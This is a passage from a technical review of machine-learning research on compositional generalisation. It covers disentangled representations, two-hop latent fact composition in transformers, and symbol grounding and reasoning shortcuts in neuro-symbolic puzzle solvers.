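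### Separate codes do not guarantee new combinations

If networks fail because they merge parts that should stay separate, a natural remedy is to keep them separate inside the network. Researchers call a representation disentangled when each property of the input, such as shape or position, has its own component. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested whether disentanglement helps, using networks that compress a picture into a few numbers and then redraw it.

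Montero and colleagues first sorted pictures of simple shapes into 243 blocks, according to shape, size, rotation and position, and left one block out of training. Every model could redraw the missing pictures. Then they left out all squares in the right half of the picture, while still training the networks on squares on the left and other shapes on the right, and every model failed to redraw the missing squares. The more disentangled models often drew the most similar shape that they had seen in that position, and the more entangled ones tended to draw a blob in the right place. Disentanglement made no difference to how well a network generalised. Even when the researchers removed the part that compresses the picture and gave the drawing part the true shape, size, rotation and position as separate numbers, it could not draw the missing combinations. They concluded that the models had succeeded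 with the single missing block because it was similar to the training pictures.

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, traced how the failure happens. Their network received a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, encoded separately, and had to draw a blurred spot at that position. The training positions formed a square ring, so they included every horizontal and every vertical value but no position in the central hole. When given a position in the hole, the network drew several spots because it was overlaying training pictures that shared one of the two coordinates. Layer-by-layer measurements showed that the coordinates started out separate and became mixed on the way to the output.

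Liang and colleagues found two remedies. One gives each coordinate its own image-shaped grid inside the network and adds a penalty to the loss that keeps these grids simple. Without the penalty, this network had the lowest error on positions like those in training but the highest on withheld ones. With it, the network did much better on the withheld positions. The penalty changes the training objective, but it isn't an explicit reasoning objective because it acts on the weights and does not score any intermediate step.

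The other remedy changes only the training data. The researchers added pictures of single stripes, one for each horizontal and each vertical value. When given a new pair of coordinates, a network trained on stripes alone drew a cross, the sum of the two stripes. When the training set also included a few ordinary spots, the network learned to draw a single spot where the stripes meet. The number of examples it needed grew in proportion to the picture's width in pixels, N, compared with roughly N³ when it trained on spots alone. These are toy networks, and Liang and colleagues leave open whether the same remedies work in large models.

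The value of disentanglement remains unsettled in newer work. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) focuses on cases where the properties interact, because models with highly disentangled representations can still fail there. Lippl and Stachenfeld's results suggest that findings are mixed partly because success depends on details that differ between studies, such as depth, the type of unit and the choice of held-out combinations.

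### Compositional codes inside trained networks

Large language models handle many combinations well, which suggests that they have learned to separate parts to some extent on their own. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for a form of separation that Smolensky proposed in 1990, which binds a vector for each element, such as a word or a letter, to a vector for its role.

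Their method fits a formula of this type to the vectors a trained network produces, replaces those vectors with the formula's, and checks whether the network still gives the right answer. They first tried it on small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When the roles marked each letter's position from both ends of the list, the answers stayed right at least 97% of the time on average in every case. They then applied the method to GPT-OSS, an openly available language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. With the substituted vectors, the model's accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

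The network also responds to changes in these codes. For a sentence such as "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the code for "polite" describing the object and added the code for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the sentence had described the economists as polite. Across 31 types of edit, it gave the intended answer 90% of the time on average.

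This makes the failures on tests such as SCAN and COGS more puzzling. A network that binds words to roles by a general formula should handle "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence after training on it only as a subject, yet networks often fail to. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional codes that follow the formula only for the word-role pairings in its training data.

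The paper's evidence for this explanation is a thought experiment about word2vec, an early method that gives every word a vector. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen". But word2vec is a table with a separate entry for each word, so if "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would not have moved its entry to the right place and the pattern would fail. A system can therefore have compositional codes without being able to extend them to new words. The example does not establish that transformers work this way, since they compute vectors instead of only looking them up.

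One of McCoy and colleagues' experiments shows that their network's codes for familiar pairings are systematic, but it does not test the explanation. They fitted their formula without certain pairings, such as the letter C in third place, and it usually still predicted the network's codes for those pairings well. But the network itself had trained on lists with C in third place. To test the explanation, researchers would need to withhold a pairing from the network's training and then check whether its code for that pairing fits the formula. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) offers a suitable measure, the error in deriving the code of a whole expression from the codes of its parts. In its experiments, this error distinguished models that had learned compositional codes from models that relied on memorisation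 or spurious correlations.

The networks that failed on *CTL++* had two codes for the same symbol, one for each group of functions, which fits the idea that codes form separately for the pairings that occur in training. But missing codes cannot be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues supplied correct, separate codes for the unseen pairs and their networks still drew the wrong picture. Later layers may also fail to use good codes.

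### When a preference for simple solutions helps

Many studies have found that neural networks favour simple functions, and a combination rule is usually simpler than a list of cases, so there is reason to expect networks to learn the rule. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with four objects and four possible outputs, which allow 256 different mappings. In eight of these, each property of the object controls one part of the output. Another 16 also give each object its own output, but without this pattern, so they take longer to describe. A learner that favours short descriptions and must tell the objects apart should therefore learn one of the eight. But four other mappings are even simpler because they give every object the same output, and only the training data rules them out.

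Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more exact account of when simplicity leads to the right rule. They treat a network as a learner that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe a solution p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of bits per example that p wastes through imperfect predictions. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 600 bits and wastes 0.1. The shortcut is cheaper up to 1,250 examples, and the rule is cheaper after that.

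They tested this by having networks sort pictures of digits into smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue, and a watermark was a reliable clue that required memorising many patterns. As the training set grew, the networks' reliance on these clues changed as the formula predicts.

By this account, simplicity favours the rule only if the training data contains cases that the shortcut gets wrong. The shortcut 2x + 3 gets every example of "double, then add three" right, so more examples of that kind never make the two separate steps the simpler solution. More variety helps because it makes the shortcut waste more bits. This may be why ten times as many examples did not help the networks in *COGITAO*, since the extra examples showed the same few sequences on new grids. A different training objective can also put a shortcut at a greater disadvantage, though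 a penalty for breaking logical rules allows other shortcuts.

The rule must also be simple for the particular network, because how hard a solution is to describe depends on the learner. In the kernel models, training favours the solution with the smallest weights. In the hardest version of the task with the cue, many models therefore relied on the cue and memorised the exceptions, although the intended rule is easier to state.

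More data can also eventually lead a network away from the rule. Suppose a third solution takes 5,000 bits to describe and wastes no bits on the examples, because it identifies each example's source and uses that source's peculiarities. With the figures above, this solution takes fewer bits in total than the rule after 44,000 examples. Marty and colleagues expect a network to switch then from the rule to this kind of solution, which may fail on any new source.

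## Why can a model know two facts and fail to combine them?

King George III issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763, and he died in 1820. A model that has learned both facts should be able to answer "In what year did the issuer of the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?". This is a two-hop question, because the answer depends on two facts. George III, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity. Language models usually do well on such questions if they write down the bridge entity first, but much worse if they must answer immediately. Researchers like these questions because they can check whether a model knows each fact separately. If it knows both and still fails, the failure must come from combining them.

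### Two lookups in one pass

A model that answers at once has a single pass through its layers to find the year. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) traced how a small eight-layer transformer combines two facts in one pass. By their account, the lower layers would look up the first fact about the Proclamation and produce an internal code for George III. The upper layers would then combine this code with "year of death" to look up the second fact. The second lookup has to happen higher up than the first because a layer can use only what earlier layers have produced.

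If someone asks "In what year did George III die?", the lower layers can find the year because the name is in the question. For the two-hop question, the network needs the same fact in its upper layers, because the lower layers have to identify George III first. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own parameters, so the network has to learn the fact twice.

### Late generalisation

Wang and colleagues trained a network from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 random facts. It trained on every fact individually and on two-hop questions, which combine two facts. These questions were built from 95% of the facts, with about seven questions per fact. After about 14,000 steps, the network got over 99% of its training examples right but had never scored above 9.2% on new two-hop questions built from the same 95%. After about fifty times as many steps, it answered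 these new questions almost perfectly. Generalisation that comes long after a network has fitted its training data is known as grokking.

Wang and colleagues explain it by how much each solution has to store. A network that memorises the answers must store about 274,000 two-hop answers as well as the 40,000 facts, while one that performs two lookups needs at most two copies of the facts. Training includes weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards small values and so slowly favours the solution that stores less. This explanation fits the finding of Marty and colleagues that networks settle on a rule once the alternatives take longer to describe. It also fits two other results. The network generalised sooner when there were more two-hop questions per fact, and with 18 per fact it reached 96.7% before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the world while keeping the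 same number of questions per fact made no such difference.

The network scored zero on two-hop questions built from the facts set aside, even after two million training steps, although it could recall each fact individually. It failed because the efficient solution keeps copies in the upper layers only of facts that have been the second hop of a training question, and the facts set aside had never been used that way.

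A second task supports this explanation. The researchers trained the same kind of network to compare two entities, for instance to tell which of two people is younger. This also takes two facts, but the network can look up both at the same time in its lower layers, and it succeeded with facts it had never used in a comparison.

### The second hop decides

In Wang and colleagues' test, the network had learned both facts only on their own, not as part of a combination. Later studies varied this separately for the first and second fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on a similar world and tested all four cases in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. The last column gives results for a looped transformer, which runs the same layers twice.

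| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | about 100% | 100% |
| Learned only singly | Used in two-hop training | over 80% | 97% |
| Used in two-hop training | Learned only singly | almost 0% | 97% |
| Learned only singly | Learned only singly | almost 0% | 84% |

An ordinary transformer can therefore use a fact it has only seen alone as the first step in combining two facts, but not as the second. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, had found the same asymmetry and tested it more directly. They kept certain facts out of the second step in all training questions, but left them in the first. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts second, and did as well as before on the rest. The more often a fact came second in training,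 the sooner the network learned to use it there.

They also found that a network trained only on two-hop questions, without the single facts, still learned to answer new two-hop questions. Adding the single facts mainly made it learn this sooner. A transformer reads from left to right, so when it reaches "issuer" it is in the same internal state whether the sentence will ask for the issuer or for his year of death. Training on the single fact pushes that state towards identifying George III, which also helps with the two-hop question. Identifying the bridge isn't enough to answer the question, though. Early in training, before their network could answer any new two-hop questions, Ye and colleagues could already read the right bridge from its internal state 92% of the time.

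According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, training on single facts mostly teaches the upper layers to turn a finished result into an output word. When the network trains on "George III died in 1820", the lower layers have already found 1820, so the upper layers aren't trained to look anything up. On single facts, a simple linear formula predicted the network's final state from its state at layer 5 almost perfectly, but it did much worse on two-hop questions. Accuracy on single facts hardly changed when the researchers stopped the upper layers from attending to the subject, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero when they stopped the same layers from attending to the bridge.

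They then gave the upper layers the missing practice by training only those layers on the facts set aside, written in the network's internal codes, without adding new kinds of two-hop question. Accuracy rose substantially in both cases that had failed.

### Running the same layers twice

The looped transformer doesn't need two copies. The first pass finds George III, and the second looks up his year of death in the same layers that learned it as a single fact. The gains in the table are large but depend on the size of the network. In another comparison in the same paper, the looped network scored about 80% in the second case and 60% in the last, while a four-layer version scored only about 10% in the last. On natural-language facts taken from Wikidata, looped networks scored 74 to 79% when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions and 62 to 66% when both were.

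Those networks also had about seven two-hop training questions per fact. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used two per fact and also tested a separate set of entities that never appeared in two-hop training. A plain looped transformer scored 71.1% on new questions about entities that had appeared there and 8.3% on questions about those that had not.

After the first pass, the network gave the correct bridge a probability of practically 1, even for unfamiliar entities. But its internal vector pointed in a rather different direction from the bridge's embedding, the vector that stands for an entity when its name occurs in the text. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was about 0.3. The layers had learned to look up facts from embeddings, but in the second pass they received this different vector. When Fu and colleagues replaced half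 of it with the bridge's embedding, without further training, accuracy rose to nearly 100% on both sets of questions. Their design, DiscoLoop, therefore feeds the embedding of the predicted word back at every position between passes, and they report near-perfect scores for it.

### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, addressed the same mismatch by changing the training data. In an invented world, a network can fit its training facts while using unrelated internal representations for "George III" as an answer and "George III" as the subject of a new question. The researchers added examples whose input and correct output are the same name. With these "identity bridges", networks that had trained on no two-hop questions answered them almost perfectly in the simplest version of the task. Keeping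 only a portion of the identity examples lowered accuracy to about that portion.

They also proved that, on this simplest version, a one-layer model succeeds with the identity examples and fails without them. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar pair of results in another simplified setting.

However, the one-layer model doesn't reason in two steps. It scores each possible answer by adding separate contributions from the words of the question, much as the additive models of Lippl and Stachenfeld do. Training on the identity examples makes "Royal Proclamation" itself raise the score for 1820, so the model never has to find George III. This shortcut works as long as each subject leads to one answer. When Lin and colleagues raised the number of possible first relations from one to nine, so that each subject led to several answers, accuracy fell steadily in the one-layer model, GPT-2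 and three newer transformer designs. Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay recovered much of the lost accuracy.

### What the next-token loss adds

Wang, Ye, Fu and their colleagues all trained their networks to predict only the answer, whereas language models train on every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this difference matters, using the same kind of world as Fu and colleagues and a small artificial language. In that language, the example would be "Proclamation 's issuer 's death-year is 1820", and the single fact "Proclamation 's issuer is George-III". Training included 10,000 single facts about two separate groups of 500 entities, and 10,000 two-hop sentences about the first group only. The crucial test used two-hop questions about the second group, whose members had never served as a bridge in training.

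An ordinary eight-layer transformer, a looped one and DiscoLoop all scored at most 1.2% on this test, however they were trained. The DiscoLoop result contradicts Fu and colleagues' findings. Zhang and Chen found that DiscoLoop answered the training questions from memory in the first pass, and that the second pass copied the answer that the design fed back. When they blocked the feedback at the answer position and used Fu and colleagues' original format, two runs reached 97% and 100%. They could not determine which training setting had let the original runs avoid copying.

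They therefore built Baton, a family of looped transformers that feed the bridge to the second pass as an embedding, but in a separate slot. They propose three conditions for this kind of generalisation, based on which models succeeded and which failed. Both lookups must run the computation that answers single-fact questions, the bridge must arrive as an embedding, and the answer position must not be able to copy the answer from the first pass. When they deliberately broke the second condition by passing on the bridge as a raw internal state, accuracy on the second group fell from 99% to 2%, as they had predicted.

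The next-token loss interferes with the first condition. After "Proclamation 's issuer 's", the network needs to have George III ready for the second lookup, but the loss trains it to predict the next word, "death-year". In the simplest version of Baton, one internal state has to hold both George III and the prediction of the next word. This version scored 100% on the second group with answer-only training and 0% with next-token training. Removing only the second relation from the next-token targets raised its peak accuracy to 93%, but accuracy later fell back to 6%.

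In another version, Baton-Q₀, a separate stream with no target finds the bridge. Its accuracy reached 99% and stayed there with answer-only training, but with next-token training it rose to 78% on average and then fell to 49%.

One possible cause of the decline is that the next-token loss rewards memorising chance details of the training set. Suppose George III has ten recorded relations, any of which could follow "issuer 's", and the training set contains two such sentences, one continuing with "death-year" and the other with "father". A network that has learned only the facts can at best give each relation a probability of 1/10. One that has memorised the two sentences can give 1/2 to each of those two relations, which lowers the loss by ln 5, or about 1.6, per sentence.

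Zhang and Chen knew exactly how their data arose, so they could separate this effect from the rest. The signal that the loss sends at each position is q − e, where q is the network's predicted probabilities and e puts all the probability on the word that actually came next. They split it into three parts:

q − e = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − e).

Here p_ref is the best prediction from the facts alone (1/10 for each relation in the example), and p_train is the set of frequencies in the training data (1/2 and 1/2). The first part moves the network towards p_ref, the second moves it towards memorising p_train, and the third is noise that averages out over the training set. The researchers replaced the target words with p_train to remove the noise, and with p_ref to remove both the noise and the reward for memorising. The table shows Baton-Q₀'s accuracy on the second group, averaged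 over six runs.

| Training targets | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Every word, as it occurred | 78% | 49% |
| Every word, with p_train where the next word is uncertain | 93% | 73% |
| Every word, with p_ref where the next word is uncertain | 93% | 58% |
| The same, without the second relation | 100% | 99% |
| The answer and the second relation (p_ref) | 94% | 37% |
| The answer only | 99% | 99% |

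Removing the noise helped, but also removing the reward for memorising made no further improvement. The harm comes largely from having to predict the second relation at all, even when the target is the best possible guess. With ordinary targets, dropping the second relation helped only partly. Accuracy peaked at 96% but ended at 61%, so the other words matter too. Zhang and Chen do not know how these targets damage the second lookup.

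They did find that the damage occurs in the second hop. At the end of training, the networks still recalled every individual fact about the second group. In 17 of the 18 runs that scored every word, they also still found the correct bridge for at least 86% of the questions. Inserting the correct bridge by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points.

Zhang and Chen doubled the number of two-hop sentences from two to four per fact, but this did not solve the problem. With answer-only training, the looped transformer's score on new questions about the first group rose from 20% to 100%, but its score on the second group stayed close to zero. Baton-Q₀, trained on every word, still declined. The looped networks that succeeded in other studies had roughly seven to thirteen two-hop questions per fact, so looping alone may work with enough of them. Those studies also used different worlds,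 so it is hard to name a threshold.

In this experiment, the architecture determined whether networks could combine facts about entities that had never been a bridge, and the loss determined whether they kept that ability. Training never scored the networks on the bridge in a two-hop question. They did best when the loss covered fewer words, which is some evidence against the claim that reasoning needs its own objective. But the experiment was narrow, because the networks had only about 3.4 million parameters and saw one sentence pattern. With a different way of encoding word positions, even answer-only training lost some accuracy, ending at 82%. Leaving the second relation out of the loss is useful for diagnosis but impractical for ordinary training, because natural text doesn't mark which words to skip.

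### Writing the bridge down

It is harder to tell how large pretrained models combine facts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that Llama 2 models reliably recall the bridge but often fail to use it in the second hop. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether such models work hop by hop at all, because the answer can become readable from their internal states before the bridge does. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts, then gave them prompts that skipped the bridge, such as "the novel was born in the city of". The probability of the author's birthplace still rose, which suggests a direct link from novel to city.

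Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts to rule out answers remembered from pretraining. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included two-hop questions with both immediate and step-by-step answers, while for another 243 it included only the single facts. On two-hop questions about these 243 pairs, the models did well when they first wrote the linking name (here, Hay), but no better than chance when they answered immediately.

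Storage in the wrong layers cannot fully explain the failure here. If facts were spread randomly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in a usable order, and accuracy should be near 50%. The researchers also forced the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the higher ones, but this did not help. A missing identity bridge is not an obvious explanation either, since pretrained models can already repeat a name.

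In a further experiment, they added a loss that pushed one layer of Llama 3 to represent the bridge whenever the model was given a two-hop question. This explicit reasoning objective didn't help either. This is one negative result on one model, but it agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that a network may contain the right bridge and still not use it.

The models could combine the invented facts without writing out any steps when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could often do so when one fact came from pretraining, too. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often directly name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. One plausible reason is that pretraining text often refers to Python indirectly, so the model has already used facts about it as a second hop. Balesni and colleagues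 warn against generalizing from either result to what language models can do in a single pass.

Writing the bridge down avoids most of these difficulties. Once the model has written "George III", the next pass starts with the name's ordinary embedding at the lowest layer. The second hop is then almost the same task as answering the single question of when George III died, and the model needs only one copy of the fact. Looped transformers that pass on embeddings do something similar inside the network. Written steps also add computation and, if the training text includes them, supervision of the bridge, so there may be several reasons for the gap between answering with written steps and answering without them.

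## Does learning to recognise symbols also teach a network to reason with them?

The networks in the two-hop experiments received names and relations as words, but a network given a picture of a Sudoku must first recognise the digits. Learning to map raw input such as pixels to the right symbols is called symbol grounding. It is a central problem in neuro-symbolic AI, a field that combines neural networks with explicit symbols and logical rules.

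Shahid and Rothe say researchers in this field often assume that a network can combine symbols in new ways once it recognises them. In an April 2026 study, they tested this assumption on picture puzzles. They concluded that reasoning needs its own training objective, mainly because one model scored much higher than another.

### Logic Tensor Networks

The study builds on *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016), in which Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced a method of the same name for training networks on logical rules as well as examples. Every object in a problem, such as a cell of the puzzle or a digit, gets a vector of learned numbers. A predicate is a statement with gaps, such as "cell … contains digit …". For each predicate, a small neural network takes the vectors of the objects that fill the gaps and computes how true the statement is, from 0 to 1. Fixed formulas then combine these truth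 values into one value for each rule, and combine the rules' values into a single overall value.

Shahid and Rothe compute "and" with the Łukasiewicz formula, max(0, a + b − 1), as in the f(g(5)) example, and "every" with a kind of average. Suppose a row has two cells, A and B, that must contain the digits 1 and 2. If the network gives 0.9 to "A is 1" and 0.55 to "B is 1", then "both are 1" gets 0.45, and the rule that they can't both be 1 gets 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

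Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the usual training loss as 1 minus the average truth of the rules over the training examples, and warn that such formulas can give a perfect score to values that don't correspond to any real solution. This happens here if the network gives 0.5 to both digits in both cells. "Both are 1" then gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, as does "both are 2", so the rules count as fully satisfied although the network has not chosen a digit for either cell. Multiplying the truth values, the more common way to compute "and" in these systems, would give 0.25, so the loss would stay above zero and training could still reduce it.

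### One turn of the loop

An ordinary Logic Tensor Network evaluates the rules once, but a hard Sudoku takes a chain of deductions, in which each digit makes it possible to place the next. Shahid and Rothe therefore built the Iterative Logic Tensor Network (iLTN), which evaluates them repeatedly. It keeps a table with the probability of every symbol in every cell, which comes to 810 entries for a 9 × 9 Sudoku with nine digits and a "blank" symbol. A perception network fills in the first version of the table from the picture.

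In each turn of the loop, the model calculates how well the current table satisfies the rules, then takes gradient steps that change the table but not the network's parameters. (The paper gives one step per turn in its description of the method and three in its training details, with a step size of 0.1.) In the two-cell example, suppose the table entries serve directly as truth values and the two rules, against two 1s and against two 2s, count equally. Three steps then lower "A is 1" from 0.9 to 0.75 and "B is 1" from 0.55 to 0.40. If "B is 2" stood at 0.45, it is now the higher value in cell B, which resolves the conflict.

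Next, the model makes the table more definite using Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities and then sharpens them. A setting called the temperature controls how much it sharpens them. The temperature falls during training from 1.0, which leaves the probabilities fairly spread out, to 0.1, which puts nearly all the probability in each cell on one digit. Unlike simply picking the most likely digit, Gumbel-softmax lets gradients pass through, so training can adjust all the earlier steps. The model then combines the result with the previous table to get the table for the next turn.

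Finally, a small halting network uses a summary of the table to estimate whether to stop. The loop ends when this estimate passes a threshold, so the model can run for more turns on a harder puzzle.

### Three models and their scores

The study compares three models. The "grounding-only" baseline takes the picture *I* and produces a completed puzzle in one step. Its loss is

L = CE(F(I), Y),

where F is the whole model, Y is the correct solution, and CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct digits. The full iLTN has a loss that adds up a term for every turn:

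L = Σₜ γ^(T−t) · CE(P⁽ᵗ⁾, Y).

P⁽ᵗ⁾ is the table after turn *t*, and γ is 0.98. *T* is the number of turns, which varies at random between 5 and 20 during training. The "reasoning-only" model has the same loop and the same loss, but it receives the correct symbols instead of pictures.

The puzzles come from a suite of Sudoku, KenKen, Kakuro and Futoshiki that Shahid and Rothe describe in *ClassicLogic* (2026). The first of three tests takes the printed clues from the digits 0 to 4 in training and from 5 to 9 in testing. The second trains models on the rule that the digits in a row, column or box must all differ, then tests them on KenKen, which also requires the digits in an outlined group to give a stated arithmetic result, such as a sum of 7. The third uses puzzles that need longer and more complex chains of deduction than those in training.

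The table shows the share of 50 puzzles each model solved. Shahid and Rothe give no margins of error, so the brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Test | Full iLTN | Grounding-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen digits | 62% (48–74%) | 8% (3–19%) |
| New arithmetic rules | 52% (39–65%) | 22% (13–35%) |
| Harder puzzles | 36% (24–50%) | 4% (1–13%) |

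The two models' intervals don't overlap in any row, so a lucky choice of puzzles does not explain the difference. But the intervals don't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers trained the same model again. The study reports one score per model and test, and on *CTL++* the same transformer passed or failed depending on its random starting point.

Shahid and Rothe report overall scores of 51.2% for the iLTN and 11.3% for the baseline. The baseline's three scores average 11.3%, but the iLTN's average 50.0%. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, which is too small to affect the conclusion.

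Both models recognised about 95% of the digits they had trained on. Shahid and Rothe take this to mean that the baseline had learned to ground symbols but could not reason with them.

The reasoning-only model started with perfect symbols, yet it scored lower than the full model on satisfying the constraints (0.45 against 0.76) and on iterative reasoning (0.40 against 0.85). It also solved 8 fewer of the 50 puzzles on average. Shahid and Rothe suggest that noisy input from the perception network forces the reasoning part to become more robust, but they did not test this. They could have done so by adding noise to the correct symbols.

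The perception network may also be solving part of the puzzle. It is trained with the rest of the model on a loss that depends on the finished solution, so training can reward it for guessing the digits in the empty cells as well as reading the printed ones. The reasoning-only model has no perception network. Whether or not the perception network helps solve the puzzle, the comparison cannot show that a model needs separate objectives for grounding and reasoning, because the two models have the same loss and differ in their input.

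### What the comparison leaves open

Despite its name, the grounding-only baseline uses answer-only training, because its loss scores the completed puzzle, including all the cells that were empty. A grounding objective would instead score whether the network reads each printed clue correctly. The result therefore shows that a network trained to produce whole solutions in one step generalises badly, not that a network trained to recognise symbols cannot reason with them.

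The two models also differ in objective, architecture and computation. Shahid and Rothe credit the iLTN's success to the loop and say it provides the reasoning objective, so they treat two of these differences as one.

The loss is an explicit reasoning objective because it scores intermediate states, but it is a weak one because it compares each turn only with the finished solution, never with the correct next step. In a run of 20 turns, the table after the first turn counts 0.98¹⁹, or about 0.68, times as much as the table after the last. A solver that placed one certain digit per turn, as a careful person might, would therefore have a high loss for most of the puzzle, while a solver that guessed the whole grid early and correctly would have a very low one.

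The iLTN applies the logical rules inside its loop, where they change the table during both training and testing. The rules are therefore part of the architecture and the computation, and neither formula includes them. An ordinary Logic Tensor Network has the rules in its training loss instead. Such a model would have been a useful fourth comparison, because it would have a logical penalty but no loop.

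In the arithmetic test, Shahid and Rothe added the arithmetic rules to the loop's calculation at test time, so the iLTN did not have to discover them. Its 52% therefore partly measures how well a fixed procedure applies rules it is given. The baseline has no loop to add the rules to, and the paper does not make clear whether the baseline received them in another form. If it did not, the researchers tested it on rules it had no access to.

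The arithmetic test, like the test with unseen digits, breaks the paper's condition that the parts be familiar, because the arithmetic rules never occurred in training. Only the harder puzzles require new combinations of familiar parts, and on those the iLTN scored 36% against the baseline's 4%. But these puzzles also test length, because they need longer chains of deduction, and the iLTN could take extra turns on them while the baseline had to answer in one step. So the difference in computation probably matters most on the only test that meets the condition.

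The original paper calls its findings "conclusive evidence", but Shahid and Rothe are more careful in a shorter version for a May 2026 conference on autonomous agents. They write that good grounding "does not reliably translate" into generalisation, and that the full model does better than the reasoning-only one "in several cases".

### Separating the loss from the loop

Two more models would be enough to separate the effect of the loss from that of the loop. The design has two architectures and two losses:

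| | Loss on the final answer | Loss at every step |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the network | The baseline | Not tested |
| Repeated loop | Not tested | The full iLTN |

It would be easy to train the loop with a loss on only the final answer, because setting γ to 0 in the iLTN's loss removes every term except the one for the last turn. If this model solved about as many new puzzles as the full iLTN, the loop would explain the gain and the puzzles would not need a reasoning objective. If it did no better than the baseline, that would be good evidence that scoring the intermediate turns matters. Other iterative puzzle solvers provide some evidence on this, but they use different architectures.

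Because a one-pass network has no turns, researchers could attach an output to several of its layers and score each output against the solution. To match the loop's computation, this network would need about as many layers as the loop has turns. All four models should also receive the same rules in the same form at test time.

The experiment would need more puzzles than the original. With 50 puzzles per model and scores near 50%, researchers can reliably detect only differences of at least about 28 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 puzzles per model. These figures assume each model gets its own puzzles; giving every model the same ones would somewhat reduce the number needed. The researchers should also train each model several times from different starting weights.

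A fifth model could test step supervision in the usual sense, where the loss compares each turn with a correct deduction from the current grid. A Sudoku program can list these deductions. The test would show whether a model learns more from correct steps than from repeated comparison with the finished grid.

### Solving a puzzle with misread digits

In the test with unseen digits, the iLTN solved 31 of 50 puzzles although it misread nearly all the digits from 5 to 9. Shahid and Rothe explain this by distinguishing the label that the network gives a digit from the internal vector that represents it. The vectors for different unseen digits formed separate clusters, and the cluster for 9 lay near the one for 4, which the network had trained on. The network could therefore mislabel a 9 and still tell it apart from a 7. The rule that digits must differ works on the vectors, so the network can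 apply it without labelling the digits correctly.

This explanation is plausible, but it leaves open what counts as solving a puzzle. If the correct rows of a 3 × 3 grid are 7 8 9, 8 9 7 and 9 7 8, a network that consistently reads 7 as 1, 8 as 3 and 9 as 4 would write 1 3 4, 3 4 1 and 4 1 3. This grid satisfies the rule because no row or column repeats a digit, but all nine cells are wrong. If the researchers compared the answers with the correct solutions, a model that mislabels nearly every new digit should have solved almost nothing. If they checked only the rule, a model could pass by writing the same valid grid for every picture.

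A reasonable standard would allow any consistent renaming of the digits, as long as the renamed clues stay in their places. The paper doesn't specify its standard, so it is hard to know what the 31 solved puzzles show. They are also hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that grounding is necessary for generalisation, at least if grounding means giving a symbol its right name.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

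The grid with renamed digits is an example of a wider problem called a reasoning shortcut. A neuro-symbolic system can obey all its rules and give correct answers while its symbols mean something other than what its designers intended. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of reasoning shortcuts. It describes them as unintended optima of the learning objective, which means that training can reach the lowest possible loss even when the symbols have the wrong meanings.

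In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues use the example of a network that looks at two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. Suppose the training set has just two cases, 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and 3 and 2 with the answer 5. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right, as 3 + 6 and 1 + 4. Given 4 and 2 together, it would then answer 7 instead of 6. It has seen both digits in training and adds correctly, so this failure of compositional generalisation comes from misreading the symbols.

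More varied sums would solve this problem, because the wrong readings would then give wrong answers. But sometimes no amount of data helps. In another of their examples, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels both as "red light" makes the right decision in every possible scene, so training it on every combination of lights and pedestrians would not correct the mistake. The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. An ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency, so one using this network would drive on when there were people in the road.

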